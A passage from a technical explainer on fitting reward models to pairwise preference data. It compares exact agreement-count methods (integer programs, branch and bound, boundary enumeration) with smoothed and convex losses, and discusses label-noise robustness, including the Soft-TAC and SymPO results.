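|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 − w | w is below 1 |
| B over C | 1 + 2w | w is above −0.5 |
| C over A | −2 − w | w is below −2 |
| A over D | 1 + w | w is above −1 |
| D over C | 1 | always |

The count is 3 when w is below −2, 2 between −2 and −1, 3 between −1 and −0.5, 4 between −0.5 and 1, and 3 above 1. A negative accuracy weight never gives more than 3, so the best count is 4.

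An optimizer that starts at w = −3 has a gradient of zero because small changes to w leave the count at 3. The gradient of the 0-1 loss is zero wherever it exists, as He and Little (2023) point out in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*. Larger steps toward the best region first make the count worse, so a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck.

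The log loss has neither problem. It is convex for any linear reward, meaning its graph curves upward like a bowl, so any local minimum is the lowest point overall. In the example, the minimum is at an accuracy weight of 0.53 and a politeness weight of 0, and gradient descent with suitable steps reaches it from any starting point. That reward also agrees with 4 of the 5 comparisons. When the reward is a neural network, the log loss is no longer convex in the parameters, but it still has a useful gradient.

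### Why no fast method always works

Trying every interval is easy with one weight, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion.

Cohen, Schapire and Singer proved in *Learning to Order Things* (1999) that finding the order with the most agreement is NP-hard. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the problem's size unless P = NP, which would make many apparently difficult problems easy.

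Their proof starts from cyclic ordering, a puzzle already known to be NP-hard. Given a list of triples such as (a, b, c), the task is to arrange all the items so that every triple appears in the order a, b, c or one of its rotations, b, c, a or c, a, b. The proof turns this into a ranking problem by replacing each triple with three comparisons, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Each permitted order of a triple agrees with two of its three comparisons, and any other order agrees with only one. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some ranking of all the items agrees with two thirds of the comparisons, so a fast way to find the highest possible number of agreements would also solve the puzzle.

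Computer scientists also call the ranking problem minimum feedback arc set. Each comparison is an arrow from the winner to the loser, and the task is to remove as few arrows as possible so that no cycle remains. The removed arrows are the comparisons that the best order gets wrong.

Finding the best linear reward, a problem called maximum agreement for halfspaces, is at least as hard as finding the best ranking. If each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, then the weights are the items' rewards. Any method that finds the best linear reward therefore also finds the best ranking.

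These results are about the worst case, and some datasets are easy. If an order agrees with every comparison, we can find it by repeatedly removing an item that has not lost to any remaining item. If some linear reward agrees with every comparison, a linear program will find one quickly. The log loss has no minimum in that case, because scaling up such a reward always lowers the loss.

A rough approximation is easy too. Every comparison agrees with either a given order or its reverse, so one of the two must agree with at least half of the data. Cohen and colleagues describe greedy algorithms guaranteed to come reasonably close to the best order, but not necessarily to find it.

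### Ranking items with an integer program

An integer program is an optimization problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Pedings, Langville and Yamamoto (2010), in *A Minimum Violations Ranking Method*, use one to rank sports teams. For each pair of items, a variable x_ij equals 1 if item i ranks above item j and 0 otherwise. For the five comparisons, with each answer free to have any reward, the program is:

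maximize x_AB + x_BC + x_CA + x_AD + x_DC

subject to

- x_ij + x_ji = 1 for every pair of answers
- x_ij + x_jk + x_ki ≤ 2 for every triple of answers
- every x is 0 or 1

The first constraint ranks exactly one item in each pair above the other. The second rules out cycles of three items, and together they rule out longer cycles too.

The cycle constraints make the program large. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2) of them for n items, or nearly a billion for 1,000 items. Most turn out to be unnecessary, so Pedings and colleagues start with none and add them only when a solution breaks them. The method works as follows on the example:

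1. Without any cycle constraints, the solver sets all five variables to 1 and reports a count of 5.
2. This solution contains two cycles, A-B-C and A-D-C. Add x_AB + x_BC + x_CA ≤ 2 and x_AD + x_DC + x_CA ≤ 2.
3. Solve again. The left sides of the new constraints add up to the count plus x_CA, so the count plus x_CA is at most 4. The solver reaches 4 by setting x_CA to 0 and the other four variables to 1.

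No cycle remains, so this is an exact fit, and the addition in step 3 is a proof that no order can do better.

Two orders (A, B, D, C and A, D, B, C) reach this count because nobody compared B with D. Such ties are common. Park's *On Minimum Violations Ranking in Paired Comparisons* gives the example of two unbeaten items at the top, which can trade places without changing the count. Pedings and colleagues check whether swapping each pair of neighbors in the finished ranking would change the objective. In a ranking of twelve college basketball teams, they found four equally good orders this way. The check cannot find alternatives that require moving several items at once.

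Their own objective is stricter than the agreement count because it penalizes both upsets and wins by a smaller margin than the ranking implies. The same constraints work for either objective, and only the objective's coefficients change.

A common shortcut is to let each variable take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that is much easier to solve. If the solution consists of whole numbers, it is also the best ranking. If not, its value is still an upper bound on the number of agreements any ranking can reach. For example, a fractional optimum of 812.4 means that no ranking agrees with more than 812 comparisons. Fractions often just indicate ties. Pedings and colleagues generated a hundred random nine-item problems before they found one whose best solution was necessarily fractional.

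The shortcut does not always work, because the cycle constraints do not fully describe the set of possible rankings. According to *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021), a complete and usable list of constraints would lead to a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem. Exact solvers therefore add more constraints where these help, and otherwise split the problem into cases. This combination, called branch-and-cut, was the state of the art when *Estimating Maximally Probable Constrained Relations by Mathematical Programming* (2014) appeared.

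### Fitting a linear reward with a mixed-integer program

A reward that must score new answers needs features. Florios and Skouras (2008), in *Exact computation of max weighted score estimators*, showed how to fit such a reward exactly with a mixed-integer program, in which the weights can be any numbers but each observation also has a variable that must be 0 or 1. For the five comparisons, let s equal 1 when the reward agrees with a label. With w₁ fixed at 1 and w between −5 and 5, the program is:

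maximize s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅

subject to

- 1 − w ≥ ε − 10(1 − s₁)
- 1 + 2w ≥ ε − 10(1 − s₂)
- −2 − w ≥ ε − 10(1 − s₃)
- 1 + w ≥ ε − 10(1 − s₄)
- 1 ≥ ε − 10(1 − s₅)
- every s is 0 or 1

The left side of each constraint is the reward gap from the first table. When s is 1, the last term is zero and the gap must be at least ε, a small positive number. When s is 0, the gap only has to be at least ε − 10, which holds for every permitted w. The 10 is a "big M", a constant large enough to switch a constraint off.

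The margin ε is there because solvers cannot handle strict inequalities such as "greater than zero". *Exact Computation of Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* (Shin and Todorov, 2020) suggests a value such as one millionth. Without a margin, a solver free to choose both weights could set them to zero. Every gap would then be zero, all five constraints would hold, and the program would report a perfect count for a reward that gives every answer the same score.

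Fixing w₁ at 1 also excludes the all-zero reward, but it assumes that accuracy makes an answer better. If the sign is unknown, the program has to run again with w₁ = −1. *Computation of Horowitz's work-trip mode choice model estimates*, GAMS's published version of the Florios and Skouras program in its own optimization language, fixes one coefficient at 1 but has no margin, so it would count an exact tie as an agreement.

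Solvers avoid checking all 32 combinations of the five binary variables by using branch and bound. They pick a variable, consider its two values separately, and let the remaining binary variables take fractional values. For the example:

1. Set s₃ to 0, which gives up on C beating A. The linear program returns 4, with every other s equal to 1, so 4 is achievable.
2. Set s₃ to 1, which forces w below −2. At the best permitted w, s₂ can be at most about 0.7 and s₄ about 0.9, so the total is at most 4.6. Real counts are whole numbers, so nothing in this branch can beat 4.

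Two linear programs are enough to prove that 4 is the best count. A larger big M makes the bound looser. With the smallest constant that works for each constraint instead of 10, the second bound would be 4.4. With a constant of 1,000, it would be 4.996, which only just rules out a count of 5. In larger datasets, where the best count is well below the total, the solver has to split many more branches when bounds are this loose.

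The exact fit is not unique here either. Every politeness weight w between −0.5 and 1 gives a count of 4, but the reward ranks B above D when w is positive and D above B when w is negative. The solver returns one of these weights, although the others fit the data equally well.

### Checking every boundary

Another exact method uses the fact that the count can change only where some reward gap is zero. With two features, a reward's direction is a point on a circle, and each comparison has a zero gap at two opposite points. Five comparisons therefore divide the circle into ten arcs. Each arc gives one combination of right and wrong labels, so checking one reward from each arc covers the ten combinations that are possible, out of 32, and finds the best count.

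The same idea works in higher dimensions and applies to classification as well as comparisons. To fit a linear reward, we subtract the loser's features from the winner's in each comparison, then look for a hyperplane through the origin that leaves as many of these differences as possible on its positive side. This is linear classification without a constant term.

He and Little proved that, for N points with D features, it is enough to check the boundaries that pass through D of the points. Tilting such a boundary slightly can put each of those D points on its correct side. Their algorithm takes time of order N^(D+1), so it can handle many points or many features, but not both. A reward has no constant term, so only D − 1 comparisons determine each boundary. With 1,000 comparisons, there are about 500,000 boundaries to check for three features, 41 billion for five and 2.7 × 10²¹ for ten.

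The proof assumes that the points are in general position, meaning they do not line up in special ways. Comparison data often violate this assumption. Repeated judgments of the same pair have identical feature differences, and the three differences around a triangle of items always sum to zero. Merging repeated judgments into one weighted comparison solves the first problem. To handle triangles when there are three or more features, the algorithm would also have to check the regions that meet at each candidate boundary, because tilting the boundary can no longer correct every comparison that lies on it.

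He and Little compared exact fits with a support vector machine, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis on six small datasets, with 72 to 975 points and two to six features. On the training data, the exact fit was 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of the three. An exact fit is always at least as accurate as the others there, so the interesting result is how small the difference was on some datasets. The comparison doesn't test whether a better fit to the training data leads to better predictions on new data.

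### The sizes that solvers can handle

A classic test dataset from the late 1960s records whether 842 commuters in Washington, DC traveled to work by car or by other means. This is comparison data because each person chose one of two options, and the features include the differences in cost and travel time. Florios and Skouras computed exact estimates for this dataset in what they call reasonable time. The estimates led to a different economic interpretation from the one that earlier approximate searches had suggested.

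Shin and Todorov found something similar when they looked for a linear score that ranks women in the labor force above women outside it. Their sample had 55 women in the labor force and 45 outside it, which makes 2,475 pairs. Within ten minutes, the mixed-integer program found weights that ordered about 2,119 pairs correctly, but it used its whole time limit, so a higher count may be possible. A standard local search reached 2,066 in a quarter of a second, but it reversed the sign of the weight on having children aged 6 to 18. Another approximate method, based on random sampling, reached 2,108 in about two seconds.

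The largest problems in these works give an idea of what is practical:

| Method | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking program (Pedings and colleagues) | About 1,000 items | Solved in under 10 minutes |
| Mixed-integer program (Shin and Todorov) | 400 observations with yes-or-no outcomes, 20 features | Solved in a median of 1.5 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program (Shin and Todorov) | 400 observations with yes-or-no outcomes, 10 features | Usually unsolved after 10 minutes, but within 0.3% of the bound |
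| Mixed-integer program (Shin and Todorov) | 400 observations with numerical outcomes, 20 features | Usually unsolved after 10 minutes, up to 6% from the bound |
| Boundary enumeration (He and Little) | 975 points, 3 features | Solved |

The percentages in the table are optimality gaps, which measure how far the best solution found is from the solver's upper bound. A gap of zero proves that this solution is optimal, and a small gap means the optimum can be only slightly better.

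How hard a problem is to solve depends on more than its size. A dataset of 400 observations with yes-or-no outcomes contains roughly 40,000 pairs to order, yet Shin and Todorov's program solved it faster with 20 features than with 10, probably because each added feature in their simulations strengthened the signal while the noise stayed the same, so one set of weights could satisfy nearly all the pairs. Preference data will probably be harder because they are much noisier, with up to a quarter of the labels possibly wrong.

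The problem can be easier when features take only a few values. Horowitz and Lee (2025) give an efficient method for this case in *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming*. Solvers have also improved. According to Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, early exact methods could handle at most about 200 examples. They recommend minimizing the 0-1 loss directly unless the computation is too difficult or the model must produce probabilities.

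Both exceptions apply to most reward models for language models. A network with billions of parameters is far too large for any exact method to fit. Exact fits are realistic for ranking up to about a thousand items, or for a linear reward with a modest number of features.

### Smoothing the count

If an exact search is too slow, one alternative is to replace the step in the agreement count with an S-shaped curve. Joel Horowitz proposed this for the maximum score estimator in 1992. A common version of the smoothed count is:

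smoothed count = sum of 1 / (1 + e^(−Kd)) over all comparisons

The constant K controls how sharp the curve is. As K grows, each term approaches 1 for a positive gap and 0 for a negative one, so the smoothed count approaches the real count.

When K is 1, each term equals the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice. The smoothed count adds up these probabilities, while the log-likelihood adds up their logarithms. One badly contradicted comparison can therefore lower the smoothed count by at most one point, but it can lower the log-likelihood without limit. At a gap of −5, the log-likelihood has a slope of 0.993 and the smoothed count has a slope of 0.007, so a small change in the reward toward correcting that comparison barely raises the smoothed count.

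The smoothed count is also hard to optimize, because it is not convex and its gradient almost vanishes for large gaps. A sharper curve brings the smoothed count closer to the real one but creates more places where the optimizer can get stuck. The usual solution is to start with a gentle curve and sharpen it in stages.

The five comparisons show why this works. Suppose the search starts at w = −3, where the count is 3. With K = 1, the gradient points toward lower values of w, away from the best region. With K = 0.3, the smoothing removes the dip between −2 and −1, and following the gradient leads to w = 2.9. The count there is still 3, because the smoothing is too rough to locate the best region accurately. Raising K to 1 and continuing from 2.9 brings the search back to w = 0.64, where the count is 4. The scale of the reward must stay fixed, because multiplying every weight by ten has the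 same effect as multiplying K by ten.

In *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, Nguyen and Sanner (2013) built a practical algorithm on this principle. It starts from the weights of a support vector machine and sets K to 2, then 20, then 200. At each value of K, it follows the gradient to a local optimum, then tries changing one weight at a time by various amounts. If any change helps, it follows the gradient again. As K rises, the search covers a smaller area in finer steps.

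They compared it with logistic regression, which minimizes the log loss, and with a branch-and-bound search that they stopped after 300 seconds. The table shows the number of training errors:

| Dataset | Points | Features | Logistic regression | Smoothed count | Branch and bound, 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 683 | 10 | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| Liver | 345 | 6 | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| Cmc | 1,473 | 9 | 468 | 418 | 459 |
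| Heart | 270 | 13 | 39 | 27 | 25 |
| Indian | 583 | 10 | 154 | 146 | 148 |
| Pima | 768 | 8 | 166 | 156 | 161 |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smoothed search made fewer errors than logistic regression on every dataset except Sonar, where both separated the classes perfectly. It took between 0.4 and 4.3 seconds, while logistic regression took at most 0.13 seconds. It also found better solutions than the unfinished branch-and-bound search on four datasets. Branch and bound did better on Breast and Heart, so the smoothed search had missed the optimum there, which only an exact solver or a good bound could reveal.

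Other local searches optimize the count directly. Zhang and Chen used one to rank tennis players, and Nguyen and Sanner tested one that swaps data points in and out of the set defining the boundary. The swapping search made as few errors as the smoothed search on Breast and slightly more on the other datasets with errors. It took 16 to 313 seconds.

### Convex substitutes

The most common approach is to minimize a convex surrogate loss and hope that the count comes out well too. The log loss is one such surrogate. Another is the hinge loss, which support vector machines use:

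hinge loss = max(0, 1 − d)

It is zero once the gap reaches 1 and rises in a straight line below that.

The average hinge loss and the average log loss divided by ln 2 (0.693) are both upper bounds on the share of comparisons that the reward gets wrong, because neither is below the 0-1 loss on any comparison. A very small value of either loss therefore guarantees that few comparisons are wrong, but the guarantee is weak when labels are noisy. In the thirty comparisons of A, B and C, A beat each of the others 6 to 4 and B beat C 10 to 0. The Bradley-Terry fit to these had an average log loss of 0.560, which guarantees that at most 81% are wrong, while the actual figure was 33%.

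A stronger property is consistency, which means that with unlimited data, minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the 0-1 loss. Convex surrogates have this property when each pair has its own gap that can take any value. Suppose the first item of a pair wins with probability p. The expected surrogate loss at a gap of d is

p φ(d) + (1 − p) φ(−d)

where φ is the surrogate. At d = 0, the slope of this expression is (2p − 1) φ′(0). If φ slopes downward at zero and p is above one half, the slope is negative, so increasing the gap lowers the loss. Because φ is convex, the minimum must then be at a positive gap, which puts the more frequent winner first. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, cite the general theorem, by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. A convex surrogate is consistent for binary classification exactly when it is differentiable at zero with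 a negative slope there. The log loss and the hinge loss both qualify.

The reward gap between A and C always equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The gaps therefore can't all be chosen independently, and improving the fit on one pair can make it worse on another. Minimizing the surrogate can trade off these pairs differently than minimizing the 0-1 loss.

The thirty comparisons already produced one such disagreement, and it gets worse in a version where the correct order should be obvious. Suppose the annotators compare A with C a hundred times instead of ten, again with a 60–40 split. A still beats B by 6 to 4, and B still beats C by 10 to 0. Every majority supports the order A, B, C, and A's lead of 20 wins over C is larger than A's lead over B and B's lead over C combined. The three criteria give the following results:

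| Criterion | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Agreement count out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Highest | Middle | Lowest | 76 |
| Log loss | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0 | 74 |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

The log loss puts B above A. The hinge loss gives them the same reward, and this tie counts as a miss in all ten comparisons between them.

The results differ because the two losses treat the 40 comparisons in which C beat A differently. Under the 0-1 loss, these comparisons are equally wrong however far A ranks above C, so A can move above B without adding to the loss on them. Under a convex loss, every increase in A's reward adds to the penalty for those 40 errors, which keeps A's reward close to C's. C never beat B, so B's reward has no similar penalty and rises until it reaches or passes A's.

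Duchi and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They call a set of preferences low-noise if, whenever A leads B and B leads C, A's lead over C is at least the sum of the other two leads. The example meets this condition, which is strict enough to make the best order easy to find. Yet no convex loss based on score differences is consistent for all low-noise preferences, even if it requires larger gaps for stronger preferences.

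Without the low-noise condition, finding the best order is NP-hard. Convex losses are generally easy to minimize, so if minimizing one always gave the best order, a computer could find that order quickly. Unless P = NP, a consistent surrogate must therefore be hard to minimize, which generally rules out convex losses.

There are two ways around these theorems, and both change the problem. Duchi and colleagues suggest combining many people's judgments about the same query before fitting anything. This gives consistent convex methods, but for losses that evaluate a whole ranked list, with more weight on the top places. The other way is to fit a function that is more flexible than the one whose accuracy it has to match. *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (2014) does this for classification by minimizing a convex loss over polynomials. If one of the polynomials approximates the best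 linear classifier closely enough, the fitted polynomial makes almost as few errors as that classifier.

How much the theorems matter for language models depends on how the data connect the answers. In a collection such as HelpSteer3, each sample has a prompt with two replies. If no reply appears in more than one pair, there are no cycles, and a sufficiently flexible reward function could give every pair its own reward gap. The consistency result for separate pairs would then apply. But real reward models share parameters across prompts, because otherwise they could not score new answers. The conflict then returns whenever the model cannot represent the majority preference on every pair. Datasets that compare many answers to the same prompt have this conflict even with a perfectly flexible reward function, because it must assign one number to each answer.

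## Wrong labels: what each criterion does with them

A wrong label affects a fit through the slope of its loss, which measures how strongly the comparison pulls its reward gap upward. For the log loss, the pull is 1/(1 + e^d), the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. For the smoothed count with K = 1, it is that number multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the recorded label:

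| Reward gap | Pull under the log loss | Pull under the smoothed count |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| +2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| +5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Under the log loss, the labels that disagree most with the model's rewards have the largest gradients. If those labels are mistakes, they shift the fitted rewards in the wrong direction. Under the smoothed count, those labels have almost no effect, and most of the gradient comes from pairs with similar rewards.

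The smoothed count treats a mistaken label the same way as a correct one that the model has not learned yet. A hundred correct labels at a gap of −5 together contribute a smaller gradient than three labels at a gap of zero. If a reward model starts training with a large error, such as always scoring longer answers much higher, training may therefore never correct it. Starting with small gaps or a gentle curve reduces this risk.

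### Why random flips do not move a symmetric loss

A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the reversed label add up to a constant, C. Except for ties, the 0-1 ranking loss is symmetric with C = 1. The smoothed version is also symmetric, because the S-shaped curve's values at d and −d add up to 1.

Suppose annotators reverse each correct label with the same probability e, and let d be the reward gap measured in the direction of the correct label. The expected loss on a recorded label is

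(1 − e) ℓ(d) + e ℓ(−d) = (1 − e) ℓ(d) + e (C − ℓ(d)) = (1 − 2e) ℓ(d) + eC

Averaging over all comparisons gives

noisy risk = (1 − 2e) × clean risk + eC

where risk means expected loss. If e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so the reward with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. Nobody needs to know e to find it.

Flips still make the best reward harder to identify. At a flip rate of 25%, two rewards that disagree with 10% and 15% of the correct labels disagree with 30% and 32.5% of the recorded labels. The difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.5, so detecting it takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

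The log loss is not symmetric. Its values at gaps of 5 and −5 add up to 5.01, while at a gap of zero they add up to 1.39. Since ln(1 + e^d) = d + ln(1 + e^(−d)), the expected log loss on a recorded label is

(1 − e) ℓ(d) + e ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + e × d

Random flips therefore add a penalty proportional to the correct reward gap, which shrinks the fitted gaps.

Shrinking the gaps preserves the order if the reward class is flexible enough to give every pair its own gap. If the correct labels are perfectly consistent and 25% of labels are flipped, log loss for each pair is lowest at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, which is too small but has the right sign.

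### When flips reverse a linear reward

With a linear reward, which cannot choose each gap separately, the penalty can change the order. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved this for classification in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2010). Their construction translates directly into comparisons.

Take a reward with one weight for accuracy and one for politeness. The more accurate answer is always better, but annotators reverse a quarter of the labels on every kind of pair. The data contain 400 comparisons:

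| How the better answer differs | Comparisons | Lead in accuracy | Lead in politeness | Gap in the log-loss fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far more accurate | 100 | +20 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Slightly more accurate, more polite | 100 | +1 | +5 | 0.60 |
| Slightly more accurate, less polite | 200 | +1 | −1 | −0.04 |

A reward based on accuracy alone orders every pair correctly and agrees with 300 of the 400 recorded labels. Minimizing the log loss instead gives accuracy a weight of 0.064 and politeness a weight of 0.107. The resulting reward orders the last 200 pairs incorrectly and agrees with 200 labels, no better than guessing.

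The reversed labels on the far more accurate answers cause the problem. Raising the accuracy weight widens the reward gaps in those pairs twenty times as fast as in the others, and the penalty on them stops the weight at 0.064. A one-point lead in accuracy then produces a gap of only 0.06, although a 75–25 split corresponds to a gap of 1.10. Putting weight on politeness widens the gap for polite winners, which reduces the penalty on those pairs by more than it increases the penalty on pairs with blunt winners.

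Without flips, a large enough accuracy weight brings the log loss as close to zero as we like. The smoothed count has the same best direction with or without flips. Long and Servedio showed that for any flip rate between zero and one half, and any convex loss in a broad class that includes the log loss, there is a dataset on which the fit is no better than chance. But the data must be lopsided. In this example, minimizing the log loss would order every pair correctly if the largest lead were 13 points instead of 20.

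### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

In practice, close pairs have higher flip rates. If pair x has its own flip rate e_x, a symmetric loss gives

noisy risk = average of (1 − 2e_x) × clean loss on pair x, plus a constant

Pairs with noisier labels now count for less. If every flip rate is below one half and some reward minimizes the loss on every pair, the best reward stays the same, because changing the weights cannot make another reward better. If every reward gets some pairs wrong, the weights can affect which reward is best.

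Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, one that scores longer answers higher and one that scores shorter answers higher. The longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, but annotators reverse 40% of the labels on those pairs and only 10% on the pairs where the shorter answer is better. The longer answer then wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of recorded comparisons. The reward that scores shorter answers higher therefore has the most agreements, although it is wrong on 60% of pairs and annotators reverse fewer than half the labels in each group.

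Two recent methods rely on theorems that require these conditions. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) state in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that their loss tolerates any pattern of flip rates below one half as its curve becomes infinitely steep. Their proof, based on a 2017 result by Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, also requires a reward that agrees with every correct label. The theorem therefore covers neither the length example, which has no such reward, nor the experiments, which used a gentle curve.

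Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, allow two flip rates, one for pairs where the first answer is better and one for pairs where the second is. They argue that this is equivalent to a single average rate. As stated in this preprint, the result needs the further condition that an answer's position is unrelated to its content. If the longer answer always came first in the length example, the two flip rates would be 40% and 10%. The theorem permits these rates, but the best reward would still change. Showing answers in random order fixes this. The theorem also does not cover their example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, because one of the error rates is 1 and the theorem assumes rates below one half. They acknowledge that the analysis does not cover noise that varies from pair to pair.

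The preprint also states that a broad class of losses, including the log loss, will rank all items correctly given unlimited data if majorities follow the true order and every pair appears. The 120 comparisons in the previous section meet those assumptions, yet the log loss ranked B above A. The theorem is guaranteed to hold only when the reward can reach the best gap on every pair at once. With the smoothed count, scaling up rewards that follow the correct order can approach those gaps, but with the log loss, the best gaps often can't all be reached together.

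### Soft-TAC: a smoothed count for trajectories

Muslimani and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, trained reward functions for simulated robots and racing cars. Their starting point is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which without ties is the share of comparisons that a reward orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Soft-TAC replaces the step with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1:

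loss = 1 − average of tanh(α × d)

The constant α sets the steepness and is 1 in all their experiments. Because tanh(d) = 2/(1 + e^(−2d)) − 1, minimizing this loss with α = 1 is the same as maximizing the smoothed count with K = 2.

The paper illustrates the method with five items whose features are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Four correct comparisons prefer the higher of two neighboring items, and one wrong comparison prefers item 2 to item 4. The reward is a single weight times the feature. After 40 passes through the data, Soft-TAC had raised the weight to about 2.3, while the log loss, which is lowest at a weight of 0.53, had kept it small. Any positive weight puts all five items in the right order, so the wrong label changed the size of the log-loss reward but not the ranking of the items.

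The main experiments trained one reward with each loss, then trained an agent on it:

| Task | Comparisons | Measure | Log loss | Soft-TAC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 148 | Landings on the pad | 50% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Reacher | About 9,900 per annotator | Return | −30.6 | −23.3 | 0.055 |
| Hopper | About 5,700 per annotator | Return | 991 | 1,011 | 0.40 |
| Gran Turismo 7, fast | 1,429 | Lap time in seconds | 277.7 | 270.7 | 0.003 |
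| Gran Turismo 7, fast | 1,429 | Unfinished laps | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.003 |
| Gran Turismo 7, aggressive | 118 | Times off the track | 3.9 | 7.9 | 0.002 |
| Gran Turismo 7, timid | 118 | Times off the track | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.052 |

The tests are one-sided, and the p-values for Lunar Lander and Gran Turismo 7 include a correction for multiple comparisons. Outside Gran Turismo 7, no difference between the two losses was significant at the 5% level.

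In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land between two flags. One expert compared 148 pairs of videos, and the reward was a weighted sum of eight features. The two losses fitted the expert's judgments almost equally well, with an average TAC of 0.84 for Soft-TAC and 0.83 for the log loss. The game's built-in reward had a TAC of only 0.62, but agents trained on it landed on the pad every time. Agreement with the comparisons was therefore a poor guide to how well a reward would train an agent. In a study of 11 practitioners who set the weights by hand, however, those who saw the TAC of each attempt produced rewards with an average success rate of 63%, compared with 20% for the others (p = 0.042).

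The reward for the simulated robots Reacher and Hopper was a neural network. Six or seven people had rated videos of each robot, and the researchers converted their ratings into comparisons. In Reacher, Soft-TAC did better for six of seven annotators, but one annotator accounts for more than 60% of the average improvement. Agents trained on the true reward did far better in both tasks, with returns of −3.5 in Reacher and 2,540 in Hopper.

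The racing results are the strongest, but we can learn little about wrong labels from most of them. For the fast-driving task, the researchers ranked 56 recorded drives by lap time, so the labels contain no human error. They learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept the rest of the reward fixed. Soft-TAC gave progress a weight of about 7.0, and the log loss gave it about 0.5. The TAC scores were 0.97 and 0.965, a difference of around four comparisons out of 1,429.

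So the two rewards ordered the drives almost identically but differed in how much progress mattered relative to the fixed parts. Muslimani and colleagues explain that a few comparisons the model could not fit held the log-loss weight down. A mistaken label had the same effect in the five-item example; here the cause was comparisons that the features cannot explain. The default reward, with a weight of 1.0, produced an average lap of 276.0 seconds, between the averages for the other two. Larger weights went with faster laps, which suggests that the size of the weight explains the improvement. Training an agent with a weight of 7 set by hand would test this directly.

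The aggressive-driving data are closer to the case the theory describes, because experts ranked the videos by eye. Soft-TAC's reward agreed with about 88% of these comparisons, against 78–85% for the log loss across six runs. Its agents left the track more often, but they did not overtake significantly more or finish higher. For timid driving, both rewards agreed with only a little over a third of the comparisons, probably because the researchers kept the learned weights within fixed limits and left the other parts of the reward unchanged.

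### SymPO: symmetric losses for language models

Nishimori and colleagues tested symmetric losses on labels that they reversed deliberately. They first trained a network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit had the higher reward. A Bradley-Terry model generated the original labels, and the researchers then flipped between 0% and 40% of them. The table shows how often the trained network identified the larger digit in new pairs, in percent:

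| Labels flipped | Log loss | Hinge | Unhinged (1 − d) | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

The losses in the last three columns are symmetric. The sigmoid loss is the smoothed count with K = 1, and the ramp loss replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight slope between two flat parts. With 30% of labels flipped, the sigmoid and ramp losses both beat the log loss by about 15 percentage points.

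With unlimited data, a flexible network should rank the digits correctly even under the log loss, so the limited data must matter here. The network trained on the same 10,000 pairs a hundred times, and the log loss probably led it to memorize the reversed labels. The unhinged loss has the same slope at every reward gap, so it is noise-tolerant but crude. When the overall size of the rewards is fixed, it ranks items by wins minus losses, which is not the same as finding the rewards that agree with the most comparisons.

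The language model experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats a multiple of the logarithm of π(answer)/π_ref(answer) as the reward, where π is the probability under the policy being trained and π_ref is the probability under the starting model. Standard DPO minimizes the log loss, which Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO) replaces with a symmetric loss.

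The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and, separately, on 20,000 from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged the results on 1,024 prompts. The scores are the percentage of answers that it preferred to a reference answer:

| Dataset and loss | 0% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, log loss | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
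| HH-RLHF, ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| HH-RLHF, sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, log loss | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback, ramp | 61.2 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| UltraFeedback, sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

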